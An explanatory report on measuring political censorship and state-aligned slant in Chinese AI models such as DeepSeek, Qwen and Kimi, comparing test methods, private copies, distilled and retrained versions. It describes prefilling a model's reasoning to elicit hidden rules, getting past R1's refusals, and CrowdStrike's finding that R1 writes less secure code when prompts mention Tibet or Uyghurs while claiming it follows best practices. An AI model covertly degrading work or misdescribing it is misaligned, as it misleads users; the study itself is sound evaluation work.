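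Results also depend on the task. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes an October test in which the evaluation company Vals AI put hundreds of political questions to Chinese and other models. When the models had to answer yes or no, the results sometimes changed substantially, and more of the models reasoned about what answer the test expected. When Ozerov ran Chinese models inside coding-agent software, they typically refused less and endorsed official positions less often. Programmers may therefore encounter less censorship than a chatbot test suggests, even when they ask about politics.

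### Tests of DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek's newer models still refuse often. In September 2026, the German company Aleph Alpha published a test of 967 hand-picked questions on Tiananmen, Taiwan, Xinjiang and similar subjects. V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of them, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). The Czech site also notes that Aleph Alpha sells AI systems to governments and companies as an alternative to foreign ones, and so gains from making Chinese models look bad. Aleph Alpha's questions and definitions differ from Promptfoo's, so the drop from Promptfoo's 85 per cent to about 67 does not show that DeepSeek has loosened its controls.

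The same model refused far less often in *Model Audit*, an online comparison of nine commercial models. V4 Pro refused 22.5 per cent of 828 prompts, slightly less than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 23.8 per cent. The prompts covered leaders, countries and institutions in six nations, so many had nothing to do with China. The audit also counted a prompt as refused if the model refused it in either English or Chinese. Its totals show that an American model can refuse political prompts in general just as often, but not that Gemini refuses prompts about China as often as DeepSeek does.

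Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports a third test, in which the American company CTGT gave V4 Flash, a smaller model, 152 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair was about China, and the other was similar but did not mention it. CTGT left out prompts that might trigger general safety rules, which avoids the main flaw in Promptfoo's set. V4 Flash either refused the sensitive questions or gave answers that favoured China, but Albergotti does not give separate figures for refusals and favourable answers.

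The most recent evidence concerns V4.1 Flash, which Vals AI (2026) dates to 10 September. Ozerov found that it refuses political questions at a high rate, while other recent Chinese models rarely do. One of them, GLM-5.3 Flash, answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and cited documentation by the United Nations and others. The article's description of Chinese models as refusing political questions now fits DeepSeek better than its domestic rivals. But Ozerov also found that those rivals often endorse the official position when they answer, so their low refusal rates are not evidence that they are free of political control.

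## How slanted and incomplete answers are detected

Some censorship is obvious. When testers for *Controlling information in the age of AI* asked DeepSeek to list Chinese Nobel laureates, it named several scientists, but the whole answer vanished once "Liu", the start of Liu Xiaobo's name, appeared. Other answers look complete but leave out the information requested. For *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues asked DeepSeek how many children died in badly built schools in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake. It gave no number, warned against "speculation or confirmation of unverified details", and described the government's "swift" response and later work to improve school buildings.

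A program that searches for apologies would count the Sichuan reply as an answer, and many users might too. After a refusal, users know that something is missing and can look elsewhere. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, argue that a fluent but slanted answer gives no such warning. This is plausible, but they tested models, not readers, and none of the models was DeepSeek's. Colville and colleagues think people's reactions to a mixture of facts and propaganda are hard to predict, since some may accept both and others may reject both.

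This matters for the East Asia Forum article because its argument depends on people abroad noticing the censorship. A slant that readers miss can drive customers away from DeepSeek only if someone else finds it and buyers hear about it.

Refusals can also become rarer while slant increases. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* scores answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda). Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused four of 16 sensitive prompts in Chinese and averaged 4.83 on the rest. Two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 refused none and averaged 5. Counting refusals alone would have made the newer models look uncensored, though 16 prompts are too few for a precise rate. In a separate review, people read 32 Chinese answers from a small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, found no refusals and classed 78 per cent of the answers as propaganda.

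### Comparing R1's reasoning with its answers

Researchers can look for material that appears in R1's reasoning trace but not in its answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), at the University of Southern California, did this in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times' archive of censored articles and asked R1, in Chinese through DeepSeek's API, to comment on each as a social issue in China. For comparison, they used 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II and internet censorship in Iran.

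Only 12 of the 646 prompts, or 1.9 per cent, led to a hard stop. Four produced the error message "Content Exists Risk" and eight produced a blank reply. For the others, the researchers calculated a relevance score:

relevance score = (topic keywords in the answer ÷ topic keywords in the trace) × 100

If the trace contains four keywords from the prompt and the answer contains one of them, the score is 25. The score was zero for 72 prompts, or 11.1 per cent, meaning that R1 had reasoned about the topic but given an answer with none of the keywords from the trace.

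RSF recorded similar answers from DeepSeek's V3 after asking it twice why Zhang Zhan, a journalist who had reported on the Covid-19 outbreak in Wuhan, was in prison. Both replies discussed China's "independent judiciary" and the dangers of disinformation without naming Zhang.

R1 dropped the subject most often on legal institutions, politics and history, and never on technology or the environment. Scores for the sensitive topics were lower overall than for the 20 comparison prompts, by a margin that chance would rarely produce. None of the comparison prompts scored zero, but that alone is weak evidence, because even if R1 dropped the subject equally often everywhere, there would be about a one in ten chance of seeing no such case in 20 prompts.

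The 11.1 per cent probably understates how often R1 slanted its answers. A reply that Tibet has always belonged to China contains the word "Tibet" and so scores well. The method can also overstate slant, because an answer that uses a synonym scores lower. Naseh and colleagues' much higher figure for R1 in Chinese does not contradict this result, because they kept only prompts that R1 had already censored in English.

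Qiu and colleagues also gave each trace to V3 and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. Compared with those replies, R1's actual answers more often lacked words such as "transparency", "fact" and "objective". On general themes, R1's answers used "innovation" and "enhance" more often, which the researchers link to the language of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

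This part of the study is less convincing. V3 has political restrictions of its own, so it is a poor standard for an uncensored answer. A model might also write words such as "objective" and "comment" while planning a reply, and V3 may have copied them from the plan. "Innovation" is too common in ordinary Chinese to be good evidence of propaganda.

### Scoring answers against official narratives

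The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, looks for specific claims in answers instead of missing words. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of R1, R1's May 2025 update and V3.1. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* describes a set of 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations.

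CAISI defines its "CCP alignment score" as the percentage of Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points that a model's answer agrees with, averaged across all the questions. If a question about Xinjiang has five talking points and the answer agrees with one, that answer scores 20 per cent. A model could score 25 per cent overall by agreeing with every talking point on a quarter of the questions, or with a quarter of the talking points on every question.

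DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models from OpenAI and Anthropic, though the rates were low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one dataset, V3.1's rate was 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

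Language made a larger difference for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model that CAISI tested in November 2025. It scored about 26 per cent in Chinese, close to the score of R1's May update, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It scored about 7 per cent in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. These scores are not comparable with those from September because CAISI had since expanded its questions and talking points.

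The score can also miss answers that withhold information. A bare refusal repeats no talking point, so by this definition it should add nothing to the total. DeepSeek's answer about the Sichuan schools might not add anything either, because its flaw was leaving out the number.

CAISI also has an interest in the result. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek report as proof that "American AI dominates". But the agency has also published findings that do not fit that message. For example, it described Kimi K2 Thinking as "relatively uncensored" in English. CAISI (2026) reported capability and cost for DeepSeek V4 Pro but no narrative score.

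### Reading the answers by hand

Keyword counts and lists of talking points can miss a change of emphasis that a specialist would recognise. The China Media Project noted that journalists tended to test DeepSeek on Tiananmen, Taiwan and Tibet, where a refusal is most likely. Colville and colleagues, also at the China Media Project, later studied a wider range of subjects. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency funded their study, but the conclusions are the authors' own.

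Researchers tested models from ten companies, including derivative models built outside China, and found none completely free of official guidance. They use "hard propaganda" for the obvious cases, which are short, firm replies full of official slogans. "Soft propaganda" looks like a normal answer, but it may confine all criticism of China to one short paragraph, or present criticism as opinion and the government's view as fact.

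To look for the cause, the researchers wrote the opening of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They gave Qwen3 a first line about needing to remember its training on what to say about China, followed by the start of a numbered list. Qwen3 continued the list with rules such as "Keep the answer positive and constructive" and "Avoid any negative or critical statements."

The opening line presents such rules as real, and a language model will usually continue a list that someone has started, so the output does not prove that Alibaba wrote those rules. But according to CEIAS, the same technique produced "neutral and objective" instructions for questions about the United States, Kenya and Belgium. Qwen3 evidently treats China differently, whatever the wording of its training.

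Testers can miss the slant because of a small difference in how a question is typed. NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot built on V3, gave a balanced reply in English about "the history of Taiwan as its own country". When the testers typed "it's" instead of "its", NurAI replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times.

Hand testing is good at finding such cases but poor at measuring how common they are. Colville and colleagues asked a question up to three times if they doubted the first answer, and they call their study qualitative. *Detection Is Cheap* shows how misleading a few questions can be. In a first screen with eight pairs of prompts, a March 2025 version of V3 appeared to censor questions about China more than matching questions about other places, with a gap of 75 percentage points, but the gap vanished with 32 pairs.

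RSF's tests have the same limitation. RSF put more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics to DeepSeek, Qwen and Ernie Bot, and reports almost identical results in Chinese, English, French and Japanese, whereas CAISI and CEIAS both found more official material in Chinese. The difference could be because RSF chose subjects that Chinese authorities consider sensitive and used the companies' chatbots, where a filter may act in any language. One of RSF's examples is also doubtful. DeepSeek was vague about a lead-poisoning scandal in July 2025, but a model trained before then might have known nothing about it.

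According to CEIAS's summary, Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service said in its 2026 report that DeepSeek conceals key information and inserts Chinese propaganda when it discusses Estonia's security. CEIAS gives no figures for this finding, and an intelligence service has its own reasons to warn the public about foreign technology.

The CEIAS experiment followed up the Estonian report by asking the same 40 questions about each country. It scored each answer from 0, for no irrelevant material about China, to 3, for an answer that barely addressed the country and resembled official Chinese rhetoric. Of the 551 answers that scored 2 or 3, about 68 per cent were complete diversions. The subject of the question mattered more than the country. Questions about food or geography rarely caused diversions, except for Taiwan, but questions about political opposition diverted DeepSeek 19 per cent of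 the time, so a user asking only about Kenya could encounter Chinese censorship.

### R1 and its May 2025 update

The China Media Project compared DeepSeek's versions using SpeechMap.ai data from 50 questions on subjects sensitive in China. An AI model classified the replies as complete, evasive or denied. The "evasive" group included replies made up of party slogans.

According to China Media Project, V3 gave complete answers to 52 per cent of the questions in Chinese (26 answers) in December 2024, R1 to 30 per cent (15) in January 2025, and the May update to 2 per cent (one). In English, the update remained fairly open, slightly more so than the original R1.

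The style of the answers also changed. The original R1 often wrote long replies that left out certain facts or dismissed criticism as bias, while the update more often gave a short official statement. When asked about territorial disputes in the South China Sea, the original went into detail, but the update began by defending China's claims and praised its peaceful approach. DeepSeek thus moved from subtle slant towards slogans that users would recognise more easily. Qwen's newer models had instead moved from refusing towards subtle slant.

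Some of the new replies concerned topics that had little to do with China. When the researchers asked in Chinese about Donald Trump's grievances against Harvard University, the updated model replied that China does not comment on American domestic affairs, but it answered in detail in English. The China Media Project thinks the tightening was probably caused by Chinese local governments' growing use of DeepSeek, but it has no direct evidence from the company.

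### DeepSeek V4

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily DeepSeek's 2026 models wrote social media posts making three kinds of claim. The first were harmless facts, such as Paris hosting the 2024 Olympics. The second were factual claims critical of China, such as the army's violent suppression of the Tiananmen protests. The third were claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources that had not been found true in fact-checks.

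A model complied with a request if its post kept the claim intact or made it stronger. Refusals and softened versions did not count as compliance. These are the compliance rates for some of the 19 models in the comparison, in July 2026:

| Model | Harmless facts | Claims critical of China | Claims from state-backed sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% | 62% |
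| Kimi K3 (China) | 88% | 24% | 25% |
| GLM 5.2 (China) | 99% | 92% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (US) | 95% | 77% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (US) | 98% | 90% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 (US) | 70% | 83% | 13% |

Both DeepSeek models were more willing to promote a claim from a state-backed source than a factual criticism of China. They stood out for their reluctance to criticise China, not for spreading state-backed claims, which Gemini did about as often. Not every Chinese model shares this reluctance, as GLM 5.2 showed almost none.

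The test used only English, and writing a post is different from answering a question. The 18 per cent figure also combines outright refusals with softened posts, so it does not measure how often V4 Flash slants its answers.

### How graders go wrong

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* uses other models' answers as its standard instead of deciding what a neutral answer would contain. R1's answers were unusual on China but not on 100 questions about American politics, so it does not answer all political questions differently. According to the paper, however, a less Western comparison group could change the result. Because the method measures disagreement, a correct answer will look unusual if the Western models share a mistake.

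A more direct method is to check answers against a list of facts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses an AI grader to mark each known fact as mentioned, missing or contradicted. This would show that the Sichuan answer omits the death toll rather than misstating it. Pan and Xu's accuracy test worked in a similar way. However, the list comes from 20 answers by an uncensored model, so the standard depends on which facts that model includes.

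Answers about Taiwan are harder to score because the dispute is partly about Taiwan's status. CEIAS judged 90 per cent of DeepSeek's answers about Taiwan to be useless, usually because they refused to treat it as a country. Most governments do not formally recognise Taiwan as a state either. A lecture on sovereignty is plainly out of place in an answer about food, but when the question is about the Taiwan policy of a government that accepts Beijing's position, the correct answer may closely resemble the official Chinese one.

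Human reviewers and AI graders can classify the same answers differently. In *Detection Is Cheap*, two human reviewers agreed perfectly on which replies were refusals and fairly well on which were propaganda, but their agreement beyond chance on evasion was only 0.40, where 1 is perfect. AI graders labeled replies evasive two to three times as often as human reviewers did. Yang and colleagues had two AI models grade all 21,708 answers in their study. Both sets of grades showed more official framing in Chinese models than in others, but the ratio was 1.6 with one grader and 3.2 with the other.

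AI graders may themselves be slanted. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports research in which two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, leaned further towards Beijing's views when questions were in Chinese instead of English. A grader with that tendency could accept a slanted Chinese answer as normal, which would make Chinese models look better than they are. CEIAS used Claude to score answers in both languages, and no blind panel of human reviewers checked the scores. Quelle and colleagues compared their grader, a model from the French company Mistral, with human judgements, and the two agreed on 92.3 per cent of replies.

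Comparisons between models are more reliable than the percentages, as long as the questions, language and grader stay the same. A grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually misjudge two versions of R1 in similar ways, so its errors are unlikely to explain a difference as large as 15 complete answers versus one.

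## Whether censorship remains when DeepSeek is run privately

The East Asia Forum article is right that censorship persists in private copies of the full R1. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike reports running the raw weights without DeepSeek's app or API. R1 still refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, while Western models almost always complied. Naseh and colleagues also found that R1's political restrictions remain when the model is run privately.

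A privately run copy of DeepSeek is not subject to any filter on the company's own servers, and many of the models people call "R1" are smaller versions with far fewer restrictions.

### What a tester would see

Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* reports answers that appear and then vanish on DeepSeek's own service. This is the clearest sign of a server filter. An error message in place of a reply is another. Neither should occur in a copy with no connection to DeepSeek.

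In refusals that come from the weights, R1 usually gives its stock statement without a reasoning trace, but sometimes it refuses only after working through the request. When asked to write code for Falun Gong, it often planned the whole task, including snippets of code, then apologised and refused. The same weights produced both the plan and the refusal, though CrowdStrike's name for this behaviour, an "intrinsic kill switch", makes it sound like a separate device.

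Gaps in the training data are harder to recognise. The model may discuss an arrested journalist but omit the arrest or invent a biography. Ordinary ignorance can produce the same errors, and DeepSeek has published too little to show which is the cause. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* scores the company zero for disclosing how it acquires data. It quotes DeepSeek's statements that R1's base model was trained on web pages and e-books, and that the company filters public data. Neither statement specifies what political material, if any, the filters remove.

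Gaps in the training data probably don't explain most of R1's refusals. Lingua Sinica reports that R1-Zero, an earlier model DeepSeek built on the same base, seems to have few political restrictions. Naseh and colleagues also found a way past R1's refusals and got full answers to 98 per cent of their 10,030 prompts. R1 had evidently learned something about most of these subjects before further training taught it to avoid them. A full answer can still be one-sided, so this doesn't show that the training data was balanced.

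### The same question in different copies

A user who asks about Taiwan's status could get very different replies depending on which copy of DeepSeek they use. The table combines tests by Lingua Sinica, the China Media Project, and Naseh and colleagues, who each worded their questions differently.

| Copy | What testers reported | What could shape the reply |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's website | R1 refused to answer | Server filter, weights and training data |
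| R1 on Nvidia's service | R1 called Taiwan's "reunification" with China unstoppable | Weights, training data and any settings Nvidia adds |
| Full R1 weights | R1 skipped its reasoning and said Taiwan had always been Chinese | Weights and training data |
| An "uncensored" R1 download | The model answered, but said Taiwan had been Chinese "since ancient times" | Whatever remains of the original training |
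| A copy on an ordinary computer, probably a small version | The model answered | The training of an older model, plus examples from R1 |

Nvidia, the American chip company, offered R1 to businesses for $4,500 per processor per year and promised better security and data privacy. China Media Project (2025) tested the trial version and found no sign that Nvidia had retrained it. According to Nvidia's product information, developers who use the model are partly responsible for adapting it. Moving R1 to an American host can therefore keep a company's data away from DeepSeek without changing R1's answers about Taiwan. Hosts may differ, though, since *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* found nothing unusual in the replies of a copy on Amazon's cloud.

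A downloaded model can even be more restricted than the company's own service. Colville and colleagues put the same questions to two versions of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The downloadable version followed official narratives on Xinjiang, religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy. The version on Moonshot's international website could search the web, and it gave balanced answers to some questions, citing sources such as Human Rights Watch. On others, it began to draw on foreign sources, then stopped and displayed a refusal. Downloading Kimi removes Moonshot's filter, but it also removes the web search that seems to have made some answers more balanced.

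### Small models with R1's name

The full R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for a laptop. DeepSeek also released six smaller models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. It made them by training existing Llama and Qwen models to imitate R1 using about 800,000 examples, a process called distillation. Llama comes from the American company Meta, so some of these are American models trained to reason like R1.

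Early press tests often used smaller versions of R1. Fortune (2025) ran the version with eight billion parameters on a MacBook Pro and got answers about the Tiananmen massacre and the suppression of the Uyghurs. The model also described Xi Jinping but refused to answer whether he had done anything bad, though it readily answered the same question about Donald Trump. Reports that R1 is uncensored when run on an ordinary computer almost certainly describe models like this one.

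Naseh and colleagues found that the six models censored only 0.15 to 0.30 per cent of the prompts that the full R1 had censored, or about 15 to 30 out of 10,030. DeepSeek's training examples probably contained very few censored answers, because even a small number can make a model censor heavily. When the researchers added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary examples, the Qwen model they trained censored 191 of 200 new prompts about Taiwan.

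These low rates make the small models look freer than they are. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched for subjects that the 70-billion-parameter Llama version would refuse, and found that it censored criticism of the Communist Party. They counted a subject as forbidden if the model refused at least half of their requests for help with it, whereas Naseh and colleagues mostly used questions from social media. This difference in requests may explain why Rager, Wendler and colleagues found so much more censorship. Language matters too. In *Detection Is Cheap*, the small R1 model refused nothing in Chinese, but reviewers classed most of its answers as propaganda.

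### Perplexity's attempt to remove the censorship

Perplexity, a Californian AI search company, tried to remove the censorship from the full R1. In February 2025 it released R1 1776, a version retrained on 40,000 prompts in several languages about some 300 censored topics. According to the model's description page, *R1 1776*, human reviewers and AI judges looked for evasive or sanitised replies in a test of more than 1,000 examples. The company calls the model fully "uncensored" and says the retraining did not harm R1's mathematics and reasoning.

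Naseh and colleagues' results support the claim about refusals, since R1 1776 censored none of its answers to their 10,030 prompts. Those answers were not always accurate, though. One wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 protests. The researchers also had AI judges compare R1 1776's answers with those they had obtained from the original R1 by getting past its refusals. GPT-4.1 judged the original more accurate in 58 per cent of pairs, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 62.5 per cent, although both judges may have made mistakes.

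The China Media Project was less convinced that the retraining had worked. R1 1776's English answers on most sensitive subjects were more nuanced, but its Chinese answers were largely unchanged. It still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China, and it praised the government's record in Xinjiang. Naseh and colleagues used English prompts for this comparison, so both findings could be correct.

Compression may also have contributed. Companies often compress a model by storing each parameter with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory, a technique called quantisation. Rager and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 answered freely at full precision but refused some sensitive subjects again at 8 bits per parameter. Perplexity's live API used the compressed version until the company fixed the problem, which it had done by 8 April 2025. The China Media Project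 published its results in early March, so it may have tested the compressed version. Compression alone would not obviously explain why the English answers were better than the Chinese ones.

### What survives in other companies' models

Most companies that build on Chinese models want better Japanese or cheaper financial analysis rather than different answers on political topics such as Taiwan. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, tested whether political restrictions survive retraining for these ordinary purposes. They gave 25 models 300 questions on subversion, national security and separatism from a test set published by a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University. A program searched the Chinese-language replies for refusals, such as "I cannot answer", and reservations, such as "As an AI language model".

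| Models | Average rate of refusal or reservation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 17 Chinese models | 40.7% | 0–67% |
| 4 Japanese derivative models | 11.7% | 0–35.7% |
| 4 Llama models | 5.8% | 0–21.3% |

The Japanese models varied widely around their average. Two never refused or hedged, one did so 11 per cent of the time, and another did so 35.7 per cent of the time. The model with the highest rate condemned the Uyghur independence movement as "illegal, violent and destructive". All four had received extra training on Japanese text, and Ito and Takaguchi could not tell why this had removed the restrictions in some but not others.

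All four Japanese models came from Alibaba's Qwen, so the study shows how a Chinese model can behave after retraining, but not how DeepSeek's would. Many of the questions also asked for help with a dubious act, such as spreading false information to win support for Uyghur independence. A model might refuse these for reasons unrelated to Chinese censorship, which may be why one Llama model reached 21.3 per cent. The questions were all in Chinese, although most users of the Japanese models would write in Japanese.

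Colville and colleagues used Japanese to test a model that the Japanese company Abeja had built on Qwen2.5 with government funding. Asked about human rights in Xinjiang, the model eventually replied in Chinese. In one answer it described itself as developed by Alibaba Cloud and inclined to support the Chinese government's position. It answered that Japan held the disputed Senkaku Islands when the question used only their Japanese name, but that they belonged to China when the Chinese name, Diaoyu, was added.

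A slant can be hard to trace to a particular Chinese model. When the China Media Project ran Bespoke-Stratos-32B, a Californian model, on its own machine, it generated an answer that recommended an open mind about Taiwan and then called the island an integral part of China. The project presents this as a trace of DeepSeek, but Bespoke Labs built its models from both Qwen and DeepSeek, so the claim could have come from either.

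The best evidence that a company can train a model on DeepSeek's output without inheriting the censorship comes from CTGT, which did so with DeepSeek V4 Flash. According to Albergotti, V4 Flash answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the new model answered that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". AI judges from four companies compared the two models' answers to CTGT's paired prompts and found that the censorship had not carried over. CTGT tested only one such pair of models and did not establish why the censorship disappeared. The result fits the low censorship rates in DeepSeek's own small models, because a model trained on another model's output keeps much of what it learned earlier.

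Lingua Sinica's conclusion that companies find official narratives "nearly impossible to remove entirely" therefore overstates the difficulty of removing refusals, though it may be true of subtler slant. Retraining can also replace one government's restrictions with another's. Lingua Sinica reports that the Indian company Ola appeared to have adapted R1 so that it answered questions about China but refused to criticize Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Another Indian company advertised an unaltered copy of DeepSeek as the country's first "sovereign" AI, but the model's answers implied that parts of the Himalayas claimed by India belong to China.

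### Whether political training affects code

CrowdStrike's test suggests that DeepSeek's political training could matter even to a company that uses the model only for programming. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and varied the instructions by adding irrelevant details about the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They tried 121 combinations of details, including one with no details, and sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. An AI judge rated the security of the code, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 91 per cent of a sample of 85 replies.

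When prompts had no added details, 19 per cent of R1's code was vulnerable to attack. The rate rose to 27.2 per cent when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50 per cent, but it is 43 per cent, or about eight percentage points. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong also made the code less secure. In one example, R1 wrote payment software for a Tibetan financial institution with secret values written directly into the code, and its response included the claim that the code followed "PayPal's best practices".

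The evidence for this effect is weaker than the headline figure makes it seem. CrowdStrike collected only 250 replies for each combination, so the rise for Tibet is from about 48 vulnerable programs to 68. In a single comparison, chance would produce a gap that large about 3 per cent of the time. But CrowdStrike compared 120 combinations with the baseline, and about six would be expected to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold even if the added words had no effect. Its write-up mentions no correction for this. Chance explains the overall pattern less well, because the words that stood out were ones Chinese censors would be expected to target.

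The Tibet comparison also changes both the location and the type of system. R1 might write worse code for any industrial control system, wherever it is. CrowdStrike tested that case but did not publish the result, nor did it say how much the same words affected the Western models' code. The company sells security products, so it benefits when customers worry about a new kind of flaw. Its finding is worth replicating independently, ideally with DeepSeek's newer models.

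CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek meant to sabotage code. It suggests the cause may be "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to behave a certain way on one subject unexpectedly changes its behaviour on others. R1 may have learned negative associations with the word "Uyghurs" and then written worse code when it appeared. CrowdStrike has no direct evidence for this.

Political training does not necessarily make a model worse in general. In Naseh and colleagues' Taiwan experiment, scores on mathematics and science tests changed little as the researchers added censored answers. But those tests would not reveal a problem that appears only when a prompt mentions Tibet, so both results could be correct.

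### What a business can check

A business first needs to know which model it has. "DeepSeek" on a supplier's price list could mean the full R1, a small Llama model, a compressed copy or a much later release, each with different restrictions. The business may have to ask the supplier, because DeepSeek's licence lets companies build on its models without crediting DeepSeek.

The business should then test the exact copy it plans to use, with the same compression, instructions and web access, in every language its customers speak. Testing in English alone is not enough, since Kimi K2 Thinking scored much higher in Chinese than in English on CAISI's measure. Paired prompts are useful. A news service could ask about protests in China and in another country. A software company could request the same program for customers in Tibet and in Texas, then check both versions for security flaws. A firm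 that only extracts dates from invoices needs far less testing.

Passing these tests doesn't prove that a model is free of political training. Perplexity's own evaluation had found no censorship in R1 1776, but Rager and colleagues later found refusals in the compressed version. A model may also react to a phrase that nobody tested. American officials worry about deliberate backdoors of this kind in Chinese models, though Albergotti notes that no solid evidence has shown that they exist.

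Testing the model's outputs is least useful for finding missing knowledge. If DeepSeek removed every account of an event from the training text, a tester who had never heard of the event would not know to ask about it. Finding such gaps systematically would require the training data, which DeepSeek has not released.

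## How models built outside China compare

According to IANS, the East Asia Forum article argues that state media lead all large language models to portray states that control their media more favourably. This effect would not put Chinese models at a particular disadvantage. The claim almost certainly comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in May. The paper finds a pro-government slant in American models, but mainly when people write in the language of the country concerned. In English, the slant towards Beijing is much more pronounced in DeepSeek than in American models.

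### State media in the training data

In the first of the paper's six studies, Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public training set made from web pages. They compared its 189 million Chinese-language documents with two collections of state-coordinated text: about 423,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

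About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared enough five-word sequences with these articles to suggest copying. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the text.

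OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of state media in their models' output. The researchers took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state media and gave five GPT and Claude models the first half of each. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of ordinary Chinese web text. Their training data therefore probably included state media. This doesn't show that state media changed their answers, since a model can memorise its phrases and still criticise the Chinese government.

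### Retraining Llama on state news

The third study is the only one that shows causation directly, because the researchers changed the training text themselves. They took Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model trained on very little Chinese, and trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from the state-controlled press about similar events, and a third on ordinary Chinese web text. They then trained every copy to follow instructions using the same English data, and asked each one 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answer.

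After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer in Chinese nearly 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The other two kinds of text had a similar but weaker effect. After 64,000 articles, the copy trained on scripted news denied that China was an autocracy and described its system as a "people's democracy", while the copy trained on ordinary web text still called China autocratic. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, whose writing systems overlap with simplified Chinese.

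An anonymous reviewer, whose comments Nature published with the paper, objected that companies mix propaganda with far larger amounts of neutral and critical text, whereas this experiment trained a small model on almost nothing but propaganda. Waight and colleagues also warn that the state text came last in their model's training, when new text probably has the most influence. The experiment shows that state media can shift a model's answers, but it doesn't measure how far state media has shifted those of GPT or Claude.

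### The same question in two languages

Waight and colleagues expected that if state media had influenced commercial models, the effect would be stronger in Chinese than in English. In their fourth study, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to 70 questions about China. The researchers translated the answers so that the assistants could not tell which language the model had used. The assistants chose the Chinese answer as more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time. On questions about other countries, they chose the Chinese answer 52.8 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

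AI judges found the same pattern in a larger test, with results ranging from 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus. The fifth study repeated the test with 952 questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that people had typed into a ChatGPT interface or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. The Chinese answers were again more favourable.

These audits show a difference between languages but cannot establish its cause, because nobody varied the training data of GPT or Claude. People who write in Chinese may simply be more positive about China, and models would learn this from their writing. The Llama experiment gives this explanation some support, since ordinary Chinese web text also made the model more favourable. However, censors remove criticism from that text and websites repeat official phrases, so it is hard to separate writers' own views from the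 state's influence.

The sixth study extended the audit to 37 countries other than China, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its main language. The researchers used 6,051 prompts to compare answers in each country's language with answers in English. Where the press was less free, GPT and Claude models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language. The pattern was much the same when Spanish replaced English as the comparison.

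This result is also a correlation. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much text their people put online. Waight and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that state media best explain the results of all six studies. Their conclusion about the direction of the effect is reasonable, but its size in commercial models is still unknown.

The East Asia Forum article, at least in IANS's summary, leaves out the comparison between languages. A model's answers can be more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English and still be critical in both.

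### Newer models and DeepSeek

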